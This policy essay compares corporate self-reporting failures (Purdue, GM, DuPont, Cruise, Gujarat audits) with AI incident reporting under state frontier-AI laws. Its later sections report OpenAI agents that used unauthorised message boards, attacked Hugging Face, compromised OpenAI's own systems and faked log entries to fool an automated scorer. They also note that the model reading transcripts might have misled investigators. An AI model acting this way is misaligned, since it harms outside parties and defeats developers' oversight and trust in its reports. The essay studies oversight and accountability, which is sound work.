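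Opioid makers must guard against diversion, in which prescription drugs reach dealers or people with no medical need for them. Purdue told the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that controls such drugs, that it had an effective programme to prevent diversion. In November 2020 it admitted in federal court that it had misled the agency. It had meanwhile continued to market opioids to more than 100 doctors and other prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect of diversion.

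The DEA also limits how much of each opioid a company may make in a year. Purdue admitted that it had supported requests for larger quotas with figures that included prescriptions from those suspect prescribers, so the DEA was setting the limit partly from data that Purdue had made misleading. Purdue pleaded guilty to two further charges of conspiring to pay kickbacks to doctors and to a company that sold medical records software.

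Purdue admitted that the conspiracy to mislead the DEA ran from May 2007, the month of the first guilty plea, until at least March 2017. It continued throughout the five years of monitoring. A conviction, a large fine and a compliance programme did not stop the company from deceiving a regulator.

The federal government's second case against Purdue established the facts but recovered little money. The penalties included a $3.5 billion criminal fine and a $2 billion forfeiture. Purdue was already bankrupt, so the Justice Department agreed to accept $225 million in cash towards the forfeiture and credit most of the rest against what Purdue would give to states and local governments. The fine became another claim against a company that could not pay its debts. Members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, paid another $225 million in a civil settlement and denied wrongdoing.

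Individual patients had been suing Purdue since the early 2000s, mostly without success. Thousands of lawsuits, many of them brought by states, cities, counties and Native American tribes using public nuisance and other long-standing claims, drove the company into bankruptcy in September 2019. These lawsuits reached the owners' money, which the criminal fine against the company had not. The owners, the Sacklers, had taken about $11 billion out of Purdue in the decade before the bankruptcy, which left the company much less able to pay, as in Shavell's account of the judgment-proof problem.

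In June 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have protected the Sacklers from further lawsuits without the consent of everyone who might sue them. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a new agreement worth about $7.4 billion, most of it from the family. The agreement also provides for publishing millions of internal documents.

The lawsuits therefore obtained far more compensation than the prosecution, although most of it will go to governments and not to people who became addicted or their families. The main settlement also came nearly 30 years after OxyContin went on sale in 1996. The case supports the view that somebody with access to a company's records needs to check its description of its own compliance programme. It gives less support to the idea that private victims could have done the checking, since governments brought the prosecutions and many of the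 most important suits.

### Which causes apply to AI developers?

Hospital staff often failed to recognise harm, and AI developers face the same difficulty. A nurse may mistake a drug's effect for a symptom of the patient's illness, and an engineer may mistake an agent's unauthorised act for a customer's error. But a developer can log almost everything its agents do, which gives it a fuller record than any hospital has of a patient. Most of the harm that hospitals captured in the 2025 review came to light through record reviews and patient monitoring, so the monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed to California would probably uncover more incidents than a shorter reporting deadline.

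Lack of time is a less convincing excuse for an AI developer than for a nurse, who writes reports during a shift. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can pay people to write them.

Many hospitals applied their own narrow definitions of harm, and HHS OIG wants federal agencies to agree a common one. Frontier AI also has a narrow definition, but the legislatures of three states wrote it into law, so they can widen it without persuading thousands of institutions. A wider definition would remove the excuse that OpenAI's agents had not met the threshold, but it would not ensure that developers reported. Hospitals withheld ten of the 15 events that they had recorded and were required to report.

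Deliberate concealment is the hardest cause to measure. Purdue's guilty plea proves concealment at one company, and the gap between 94.3 and 57.5 per cent in nursing homes suggests that blame affects what people report. A nursing home's reports affect its public rating, while an AI developer's reports to California stay confidential, so the developer has less to lose by filing one. But Congress created a confidential reporting scheme for healthcare in 2005, and HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that it had fallen short in improving safety nationally. Concealment by one AI developer could also matter more than concealment by one nursing home, because so few companies build frontier models.

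Weak enforcement is probably a greater problem for AI than for healthcare. CMS can find unreported falls by comparing reports with hospital bills, both of which it already holds. California has no equivalent of the hospital bill and had to demand details of OpenAI's incidents from the company. Insurance claims and customers' security logs could provide a partial check, but only on incidents that affected someone outside the developer. An agent that defeated its developer's internal controls and went no further would leave evidence only on the developer's computers.

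## How did unreported hazards in other industries come to light?

Companies in other industries have also held the main evidence of their own hazards, in records such as engineering drawings and workers' blood tests. General Motors (GM) and DuPont each failed to report hazards that their records revealed, although the law required them to. In both cases, a private plaintiff's lawyer uncovered the evidence. The robotaxi company Cruise also gave regulators an incomplete account of an accident, but the regulators discovered the omission themselves within days.

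### General Motors' ignition switch

American carmakers have five days to report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. GM took about 20 months to report a faulty ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) describes what the company admitted in 2015. The switch turned too easily, and if it slipped out of "run" while the car was moving, the engine cut out and the front airbags could fail to open. By spring 2012, staff investigating crashes had connected the switch to the airbag problem and knew of several deaths in which it may have played a part. Some supervisors and company lawyers knew too. GM did not tell NHTSA until February 2014.

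GM staff kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, while they worked out how to present the problem. At least twice, GM assured NHTSA in presentations that it dealt promptly with safety defects. Its dealers went on selling used cars with the faulty switch, along with GM certificates stating that the ignition systems met all safety standards.

GM's engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the ignition switch fell short of the company's own specification. When customers' cars began to stall in 2004 and 2005, GM rejected an improvement to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. It had decided that stalling was not a safety concern, and a company that classifies a fault this way sees no safety defect to report. Crashes linked to the switch occurred as early as 2005, according to Courthouse News. An AI developer similarly has to judge whether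 an event counts as a loss of control before reporting it as one.

Brooke Melton, a nurse, died in Georgia in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt crashed. Her parents sued, and their lawyer hired an engineer, Mark Hood, to examine the ignition switch. Hood compared it with a replacement from a dealer and found that the newer one was harder to turn because it had a longer plunger. GM had changed the part during production but kept the part number, so the parts list did not distinguish the old switches from the new. The engineer responsible for the switch testified in 2013 that he knew nothing of the change. A document later showed that he had approved it in 2006.

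GM's staff had linked the switch to the airbags by 2012, so the lawsuit did not alert the company to the danger. But the hidden change had confused GM's investigators, who could not understand why later cars did not have the problem. Hood's work explained the difference to them and gave the family physical evidence that GM could not easily dispute. GM settled with the Meltons in September 2013 and began the recall five months later. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the lawsuit hastened the recall.

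Outsiders could also have acted earlier. In 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper linked the ignition switch's position to the airbags' failure to open in a crash report. NHTSA considered a formal investigation of the Cobalt's airbags that year but decided against it. The Meltons' case depended on their lawyer finding out why the car had failed, while the regulator had many other possible defects to look into.

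### DuPont's chemical C8

DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA, or C8) to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. The federal Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to promptly give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) any information they obtain that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. According to Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration*, the EPA complained that DuPont had failed to report contamination it knew about as early as 1981 and the results of studies into possible birth defects. HealthDay's *EPA Fines DuPont $16.5M for Teflon Cover-Up* (2005) notes that seven of the eight alleged violations concerned a failure to report data on PFOA over two decades.

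DuPont admitted no liability. A spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from the EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whose interpretation was right. DuPont, which held the data, had also made the first judgement about whether the risk was "substantial".

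The documents came out because Wilbur Tennant, who farmed land next to a DuPont landfill, sued in 1999 over the deaths of his cows. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained tens of thousands of pages of DuPont's internal records through discovery, including tests of workers' blood and local drinking water. The lawsuit thus uncovered a possible danger to thousands of people who were not part of it. In March 2001 Bilott sent the EPA a long letter with copies of the most important documents, and the agency filed its complaints against DuPont in 2004.

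Residents then brought a class action, and the settlement paid for a health survey of about 69,000 people and a panel of three epidemiologists. By 2012 the panel had found a probable link between C8 and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. A reporting duty could not have produced this finding, because DuPont could report only the results it had, and nobody had yet done a study of this size.

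In 2005 the EPA said its penalty against DuPont would send "a strong message" about keeping possible chemical health risks secret, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In December 2010 the company agreed to pay $3.3 million to settle another case over such risks that it had not reported.

### Cruise's missing 20 feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

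Under a standing federal order, Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA within a day and update the report on the tenth day. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, neither report mentioned the dragging, although Cruise had sent the agency a video of the whole accident before filing the first one. NHTSA therefore had evidence of the dragging within a day, but had to watch the video closely to notice it.

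Two California agencies had less information. The *Order of Suspension* (2023) from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) states that the footage Cruise showed the DMV on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned about the second movement from another agency, which Transport Topics identifies as NHTSA. It then asked Cruise for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, heard from the DMV that a longer video existed and obtained it on 19 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run its driverless service, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

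Cruise's employees remember the meeting with the DMV differently. Cruise (2024) published the findings of Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and its majority owner, GM, had hired. Most of the employees at the meeting said that they had played the full video, but that a poor internet connection might have interrupted it. The firm could not establish which version the officials saw, but it found that more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before the company met its regulators. The plan was to let the video "speak for itself" and answer any questions. The officials did not ask about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it.

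The written reports failed because Cruise left them to a paralegal, with little supervision from its lawyers. Before filing the ten-day update, he asked colleagues for any news about the incident, and in particular about the pedestrian's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring only to her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and filed the old account again. Cruise corrected it on 3 November, after GM pressed for a fuller report.

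Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. In November 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Cruise did this through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge if the company meets certain terms. Because the agreement was negotiated rather than decided at trial, it does not settle what Cruise's staff intended.

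The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explains that a company can break the commission's rules by omitting an essential fact, even without meaning to mislead. SB 53 is more lenient because it exempts reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

### What the companies paid

The table separates the penalties for poor reporting from other payments to the state or for public projects, and from payments to private claimants.

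| | Penalties for the reporting failure | Other public payments | Private settlements and compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | $35 million | $900 million forfeiture | $575 million to settle most civil lawsuits; hundreds of millions more from a compensation fund |
| DuPont | $10.25 million, for all eight alleged violations | $6.25 million for environmental projects | $108 million reserve for the class action, with up to $235 million for medical monitoring; about $671 million for later injury claims |
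| Cruise | $1.5 million to NHTSA; $112,500 to the utilities commission; $500,000 criminal fine | None | Between $8 million and $12 million to the pedestrian |

GM's $35 million civil penalty was the maximum, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty*. The forfeiture was about 26 times larger, but it resolved criminal charges of fraud and concealment. The figure for the civil settlement comes from KROC News' *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue*, and more than half of that money went to shareholders rather than crash victims. The government collected more from GM than the civil settlement was worth, but it did not have to keep all of it, since the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors Company* (2015) invited some buyers of certified used cars to claim for financial losses.

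DuPont's case fits the argument for liability better. EPA (2005) described the $10.25 million as the largest civil administrative penalty it had obtained under any federal environmental statute, but the company had set aside more than ten times as much for the class action, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DuPont fined $16.5 million by the EPA [US Environmental Protection Agency]*. In 2017, DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to the $671 million settlement of about 3,500 claims that relied on the epidemiologists' findings.

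The amount paid to the pedestrian in the Cruise accident is less certain, because Fortune (2024) got it from an unnamed source. If the figure is right, she received roughly four to six times the $2.1 million that Cruise paid in fines. The smallest fine came from the California Public Utilities Commission. Cruise first offered $75,000, and the commission asked why it shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld the full facts. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise paid the larger sum, $112,500.

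The consequences for Cruise went beyond these fines. The suspension stopped its commercial driverless service in California, and the company soon replaced senior managers and cut many jobs. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The DMV could act so quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate. None of the three state laws on frontier AI requires a developer to hold a permit. An official who wants to stop a developer's testing has to ask a court, as California's attorney general did in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

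Death counts in the GM case also varied by source. *GM fined $35 million for ignition switch defects* (Barajas, 2014) linked the switch to 13 deaths. By September 2015, GM had acknowledged 15. That month, PropertyCasualty360 (2015) reported at least 124, the number of death claims GM's compensation fund had accepted. The Associated Press story carried by KROC News put the figure at 169 or more. Even the highest count would not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, because the deaths occurred in separate crashes and the definition requires a single incident.

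### What three famous cases can prove

These cases include only hazards that came to light, so they leave out any that companies concealed successfully. They also tend to leave out hazards that were reported promptly, because a carmaker reporting a defect within days of finding it is rarely national news. The cases therefore cannot show how often companies conceal hazards or how often lawsuits expose them. But one good example is enough to show that discovery in a lawsuit can reach records that a mandatory reporting duty has failed to bring out.

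Public authorities can also expose what companies conceal. Prosecutors exposed Purdue Pharma's false account of its compliance programme, and NHTSA could have investigated the Cobalt in 2007. The reporting duties were still useful because, once the facts were out, they allowed the government to punish GM and DuPont for their silence as well as for the underlying danger.

Lawsuits were slow. The Cobalt crashes began at least nine years before the recall, and DuPont had withheld information for about 20 years when Bilott wrote to the EPA. Cruise lost its permit 22 days after one of its cars dragged a woman down a city street. This was faster partly because the crash left witnesses and video, which a chemical in drinking water does not. The power to suspend a permit would not have helped the EPA in 1981 if the agency did not know anything was wrong.

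Delay also weakens deterrence. A DuPont manager in 1981 would probably have retired by 2004. Even if the manager had known exactly what silence would eventually cost, discounting future payments by 5 per cent a year would have reduced the $108 million reserve of 2004 to about $35 million and the EPA's $10.25 million penalty of 2005 to about $3.2 million.

Both lawsuits depended on some luck. Bilott usually defended chemical companies, so he knew what sort of records to ask for. Hood could examine Melton's switch because it had survived the crash. A computer log might not survive several years unless the company had a reason or a legal duty to keep it.

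### When a settlement keeps the secret

Discovery gives documents to the other side in a lawsuit, not to the public. A judge can order the parties to keep the documents confidential, and a settlement can bar the plaintiff from disclosing anything they learned. GM's settlement with the Meltons was confidential.

Goodyear's G159 tyre shows how long secrecy in litigation can hide a possible hazard. Goodyear designed the tyre for delivery trucks, but manufacturers also fitted it to motorhomes, which travel at motorway speeds for long periods. Families sued after crashes, and Goodyear settled many of the cases. Court orders and settlement terms prevented the plaintiffs from giving NHTSA the company's data. The agency opened an investigation in December 2017, after a judge in Arizona had released some of the material. In June 2022 Goodyear recalled about 173,000 of the tyres, nearly two decades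 after it made the last one. NHTSA linked failures of the tyre to eight deaths and 69 injuries since 1998. Goodyear denied that the tyre had a safety defect and blamed underinflation and overloading.

Discovery had already failed in one of these cases before the settlement. The Haeger family, whose motorhome had overturned, settled with Goodyear in 2010. Their lawyer later learned from a newspaper article that the company had given plaintiffs in another case heat test results that he had never seen. A judge ordered Goodyear to pay the family $2.7 million in legal costs for hiding evidence, but in 2017 the US Supreme Court sent the award back because it might include costs that the misconduct had not caused.

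A plaintiff can have good reasons to accept secrecy, including privacy and a larger payment. If a company expects publicity from one case to bring nine more claims of $2 million each, it would gain by paying the first plaintiff up to $18 million extra for silence. The plaintiff might find that hard to refuse, even though other people would remain exposed to the hazard.

Legislators can limit secret settlements. Since 1990 Florida has barred its courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, and it does not enforce agreements that do so. In 2000, after a series of deadly tyre failures on Ford vehicles, Congress passed a law under which vehicle and tyre makers must regularly send NHTSA information about death and injury claims against them. These reports give the regulator some warning even if the settlements are secret. GM had this duty throughout the 20 months when it said nothing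 about the ignition switch.

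## What makes self-reports reliable?

A company can meet a reporting duty without telling the whole truth. The accuracy of a report depends partly on who chooses and pays the person writing it, and on whether anyone repeats the measurements. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists changed all of these at once for about half the factories in an official audit scheme and compared those factories with the rest.

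### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who measures its air and water pollution on three visits and sends the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors had to hold technical qualifications and renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed an inaccurate report.

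*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how plants could shop around for a favourable audit. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the scheme, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 of them stayed under the old system while the other 233 had a new one:

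- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

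Near the end of the trial, the same colleges also made unannounced visits to some of the plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 41 per cent did. Auditors had also placed 73 per cent of particulate readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant would pass but would not look suspiciously clean. The colleges found only 19 per cent of readings in that band.

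| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to repeat visits | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely passed | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false passes by about 80 per cent, but a remaining cluster of readings just below the particulate limit suggests that some continued. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

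About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new system was on average 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at plants under the old one. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. A few very high readings at plants under the old system enlarged the difference, and capping them reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

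In the year before the trial, the board had enforced those penalties by disconnecting the water or electricity of about one plant in ten, so a truthful reading could have serious consequences for a plant. Without that threat, better audits might have produced better information without making the water any cleaner.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new system received all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change needed the others. If nobody repeated their readings, auditors could collect a higher fee without doing more work. With repeat readings alone, a plant could still hire the most lenient auditor the next year. There is weaker evidence on two of the changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, and auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a college had recently checked one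 of their plants.

The new system did not reduce the share of plants that filed no audit, which was roughly three in ten under either system. It also covered quantities that two people with the same instrument can measure and compare, and many of the risks in a frontier developer's reports cannot be measured this way.

### Promises, inspections and publicity

The American chemical industry relied on promises with much less checking. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's main trade association drew up Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental practice for its members. In the 1990s the programme did not require outside verification. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the emissions of more than 3,000 factories between 1987 and 1996. Members polluted more than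 other firms in the same lines of business and improved more slowly.

A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 per cent between 1988 and 2001. Both studies used figures that the factories reported to the EPA, so some of the difference could be due to members reporting more honestly. However, it seems unlikely that the code of conduct improved only reporting.

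Self-policing has worked better where inspectors were active. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, a company that finds its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. If the company did not find the violation through a systematic review, that part is reduced by 75 per cent instead. The EPA can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. The policy closely resembles the scheme in Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which violators who confess get a discount on an existing penalty.

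In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had a history of poor compliance. An explicit threat of sanctions at the time of the promise also made follow-through less likely, which suggests that more pressure is not always better. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful but could not replace ordinary enforcement.

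In a 2011 study, Toffel and Short found that companies that voluntarily disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. This suggests that regulators were right to shift their attention away from these companies. Voluntary disclosure is therefore evidence about a company's future compliance, at least if the regulator might otherwise have found the violation.

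Publicity can also improve safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers with large fines, generally of $40,000 or more. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared what happened around otherwise similar workplaces with fines just above and just below that cutoff. After a press release, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and those workplaces also had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 extra inspections would have. He thought employers were mainly trying to avoid trouble with their own workers.

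OSHA's publication of employers' violations is the best evidence that disclosure alone can change behaviour, without any payment to victims. But OSHA's own inspectors had found those violations, and the employers had no say in what it released. SB 53's incident reports, by contrast, come from the developer and stay confidential. California could get closer to OSHA's approach by publishing the breaches that its attorney general proves and naming the companies responsible.

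### Does fear of lawsuits suppress reports?

The main objection to relying on lawsuits is that they discourage the candour a reporting system needs. An engineer who writes that a safeguard was known to be weak may be creating the plaintiffs' best evidence, so a company lawyer may advise writing less down. Short and Toffel found some support for this in a 2008 study of the EPA's self-disclosure policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the law gave them immunity from prosecution for doing so. They were also more likely to disclose after a recent enforcement action, which suggests that legal protection and enforcement both encourage disclosure.

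Aviation is the usual model for protected reporting. In December 1974, a TWA crew misread the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes names from the reports before adding them to a database and warns the industry about hazards it finds.

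A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within 10 days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of it from another source. The FAA can still record a finding against the pilot. The protection covers only inadvertent violations by pilots with no other violation in the previous five years. It excludes accidents, crimes, and conduct that shows a lack of competence or qualifications. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

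Aviation's reporting scheme is therefore much narrower than a protection from liability. It mostly covers mistakes that hurt nobody, and it reduces the regulator's penalty for the individual who reports. Passengers injured in a crash can still sue the airline. The scheme and lawsuits have coexisted for half a century, which is evidence against the idea that candid reporting requires giving up lawsuits. Voluntary reports also can't replace monitoring, because they don't show how often a hazard occurs.

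Healthcare has a broader protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports and analyses of its errors to a patient safety organisation, which studies them and advises on improvements. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain this material in discovery or use it in court. A judge can release it for a criminal case in limited circumstances.

The act protects the hospital's analysis of the error but leaves the underlying facts open to the patient's lawyers. Medical records, bills and other original documents are not protected, even if the hospital sends copies to the patient safety organisation. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court also held that the act did not protect incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep. If legislators copied this approach for AI, a developer could keep its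 internal review of an incident out of court, but the people harmed could still obtain the agents' logs and the engineers' emails.

Promising to keep reports secret may not bring in many more of them, because hospital staff often fail to recognise harm. A nurse cannot report an error she has not noticed, nor can an AI developer report an agent's escape that its monitoring has missed.

AI developers have less need for a legal shield for reports from their own staff, who can use an internal channel. The Illinois law requires large developers to run an anonymous channel, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The developer must give employees who raise concerns monthly updates and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary. But these reports go to the employer, and the designers of aviation's reporting system had good reasons for sending reports to somebody else.

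### Who chooses and pays the AI auditor?

California has begun to organise a market for AI auditors without requiring anyone to use it. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary.

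As enacted, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) does not require any developer to hire an auditor. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. A company may pay its auditor market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The auditor must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The agency must write procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent facts, have conflicts of interest or depart from proper standards.

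Gujarat already had most of SB 813's safeguards before the trial. Auditors there needed certificates, which the board could withdraw. SB 813 also bans payment by result, which is an improvement on a market where plants could buy a clean report. But an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The act does not provide for random assignment of auditors, a central fund to pay them, or repeat tests. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under the act's standards counts as evidence but does not decide the case.

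The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a more ambitious earlier draft of the act, which would have created a state commission to write advanced safety standards. Auditors would have used these standards to assess whether a system had kept its risk at an appropriate level for its purpose and the people it affected. The final act has no commission and defines an audit as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could pass those controls without finding that the model was safe.

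Illinois requires yearly audits of large developers, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes detailed rules on auditors' competence, screening for conflicts of interest, and publication of the report. It doesn't mention auditors being assigned by the state or paid from a common fund, so Illinois seems to have required audits without the features that made them honest in Gujarat. Illinois has protected the audit requirement itself well, since developers may comply with an equivalent federal standard instead only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous.

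In principle, the state could copy the trial more closely by assigning an evaluator from its list, charging developers a levy to pay for the work, and having a second team repeat a sample of the tests without notice. But few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw on in the trial's first year. The measurements are also harder to compare. METR (2026) reports that its estimate of the length of software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended heavily on its own choices in analysing the results. If a second evaluator reached a different figure, that would not show that the first had cheated.

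Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that audits work best against defined expectations, and that California's laws are a first step towards audits being expected or required. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by the outlet that it would prefer a federal requirement. Until one exists, outside evaluators have to negotiate with most developers over what they can see.

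### The limits on METR and Redwood's inquiry

The most thorough outside inquiry so far followed the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to examine what its agents had done. They spent two days at its offices, then four more over two return visits, which OpenAI requested to address gaps they had found. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited their study to the period from 26 June to 13 July.

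| Event | When | Could the investigators examine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents use unauthorised message boards during training | From May 2026 | No |
| Earlier activity linked to the attack | From 26 June | Yes, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later |
| Agents organise and attack Hugging Face | 7–13 July | Yes |
| Agents compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure | Continued after 13 July | No |
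| OpenAI investigates and plans its remedies | July and August | No |

The agreement was narrow in subject as well as period. It covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how far the security failure had spread (Greenblatt, 2026). A negligence case would depend on what OpenAI knew and when, and on the company's organisational failures. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the first was still an open question and that the report said little about the second.

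Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the inquiry covered "only a small part of the things that went on here", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more in judging how serious the incident was.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. They agreed with OpenAI on wording to mark redactions, and said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's other suggestions.

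METR takes no payment for such work, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The central fund in Gujarat was meant to end auditors' dependence on their clients' money, but METR depends on companies to keep letting it in. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an auditor assigned by the state would not have had to weigh this risk.

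Another problem was that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, because OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that the investigators sometimes missed for a while, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately.

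Even this restricted inquiry revealed facts that no incident form would have required. Greenblatt reports that the agents faked log entries mostly to fool the test's automated scorer, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This weakens the case that the breach met SB 53's category for models that deceive their developer, although a lawyer could argue that a scorer is one of the developer's controls.

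METR has since said that a full investigation would need to establish which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had taught the model to misbehave, and to test whether the planned remedies dealt with the cause. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. Companies often answer that giving outside investigators this access would expose trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The Indian Express that outsiders already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

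### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Later that month the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House that committed them to independent external auditors. The commitment is voluntary, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and publish.

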